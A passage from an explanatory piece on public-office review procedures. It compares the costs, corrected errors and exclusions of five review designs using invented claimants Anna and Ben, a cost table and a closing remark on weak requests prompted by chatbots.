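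The effects of the main limits are easiest to compare on the same office and the same people. Suppose Anna, whose claim is small but strong, is poor, and Ben, whose claim is large but weak, has savings. The comparison rests on these invented assumptions:

- If review is free and prompt, 12,000 people a year ask for it. Half are like Anna, with a 40% chance of winning £200, and half are like Ben, with a 5% chance of winning £5,000.
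- A review costs £30, and one reviewer handles 2,000 a year. Reviewers overturn only refusals that were wrong.
- With a queue, the office keeps five reviewers, and the wait grows to 20 weeks. By then 2,000 people a year give up, all of them like Anna, because Ben can afford to wait.
- The flat fee is £100 without refunds, and the minimum stake is £500.
- In the last design, reviews take two weeks on average. One person in ten is disputing the end of an existing payment, spread evenly over a year, and keeps it until the review.

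The costs leave out the benefits that the office owes to people who win.

| Design | Yearly cost to the office | Errors corrected | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited and free | £360,000 | 2,700 | Nobody, if the office hires six reviewers |
| Free, with a queue | £300,000 | 1,900 | 2,000 people like Anna |
| Flat fee | £420,000 surplus | 300 | All 6,000 people like Anna |
| Minimum stake | £180,000 | 300 | All 6,000 people like Anna |
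| Free, with a deadline, interim protection and sanctions for misuse | About £470,000 | 2,700 | Only people who keep misusing the right |

Ben gets a review under all five designs. Anna can count on one only under the first and last designs. Under the queue, she gets one only if she can wait 20 weeks. If the people who gave up waiting were equally likely to be like Anna or Ben, the queue would allow 2,250 corrections instead of 1,900.

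A defender of the minimum stake can reply that errors in Ben's kind of case are much larger. By correcting those 300 errors, the office pays out £1.5 million of the £1.98 million it wrongly withheld, for half the staff cost of reviewing everyone. But reviewing the other 6,000 cases would cost £180,000 and return £480,000 to people who were entitled to it, so it would be worth doing even if £200 mattered no more to Anna than to Ben.

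The first and last designs correct the same number of errors, but the first depends on the office choosing to hire a sixth reviewer. If it doesn't, the first design becomes the second. Under the last design, each extra week of delay costs the office about £56,000 in payments to people who turn out not to qualify. That is almost the annual cost of a reviewer, so the office has a good reason to hire one.

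Interim protection also makes the last design the most expensive. Most of the extra £112,000 goes to people like Ben, who have savings and usually lose. Anna hardly needs the protection, because her £200 comes to less than £4 a week. It matters most to someone who loses £90 a week and has nothing else to live on. The office could save money by protecting only people who depend on the payment. But it would have to find out who they are, and delay would cost it less.

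Sanctions for misuse save less. If 50 people each sent the same hopeless request every week, full reviews would cost £78,000 a year, and the office could avoid most of that by refusing repeats after a warning.

Sanctions would not help against a large number of weak requests from different people. Suppose chatbots persuade another 12,000 people to ask for a review, each with a 1% chance of recovering £200. Reviewing their cases in full would cost £360,000 and recover £24,000. None of these people has misused the right, since each asks once and may sincerely expect to win. A five-minute first look at each case would cost only £40,000, if caseworkers could recognise the weak ones that quickly. Refusal letters that explained the calculation might also discourage some people from asking.
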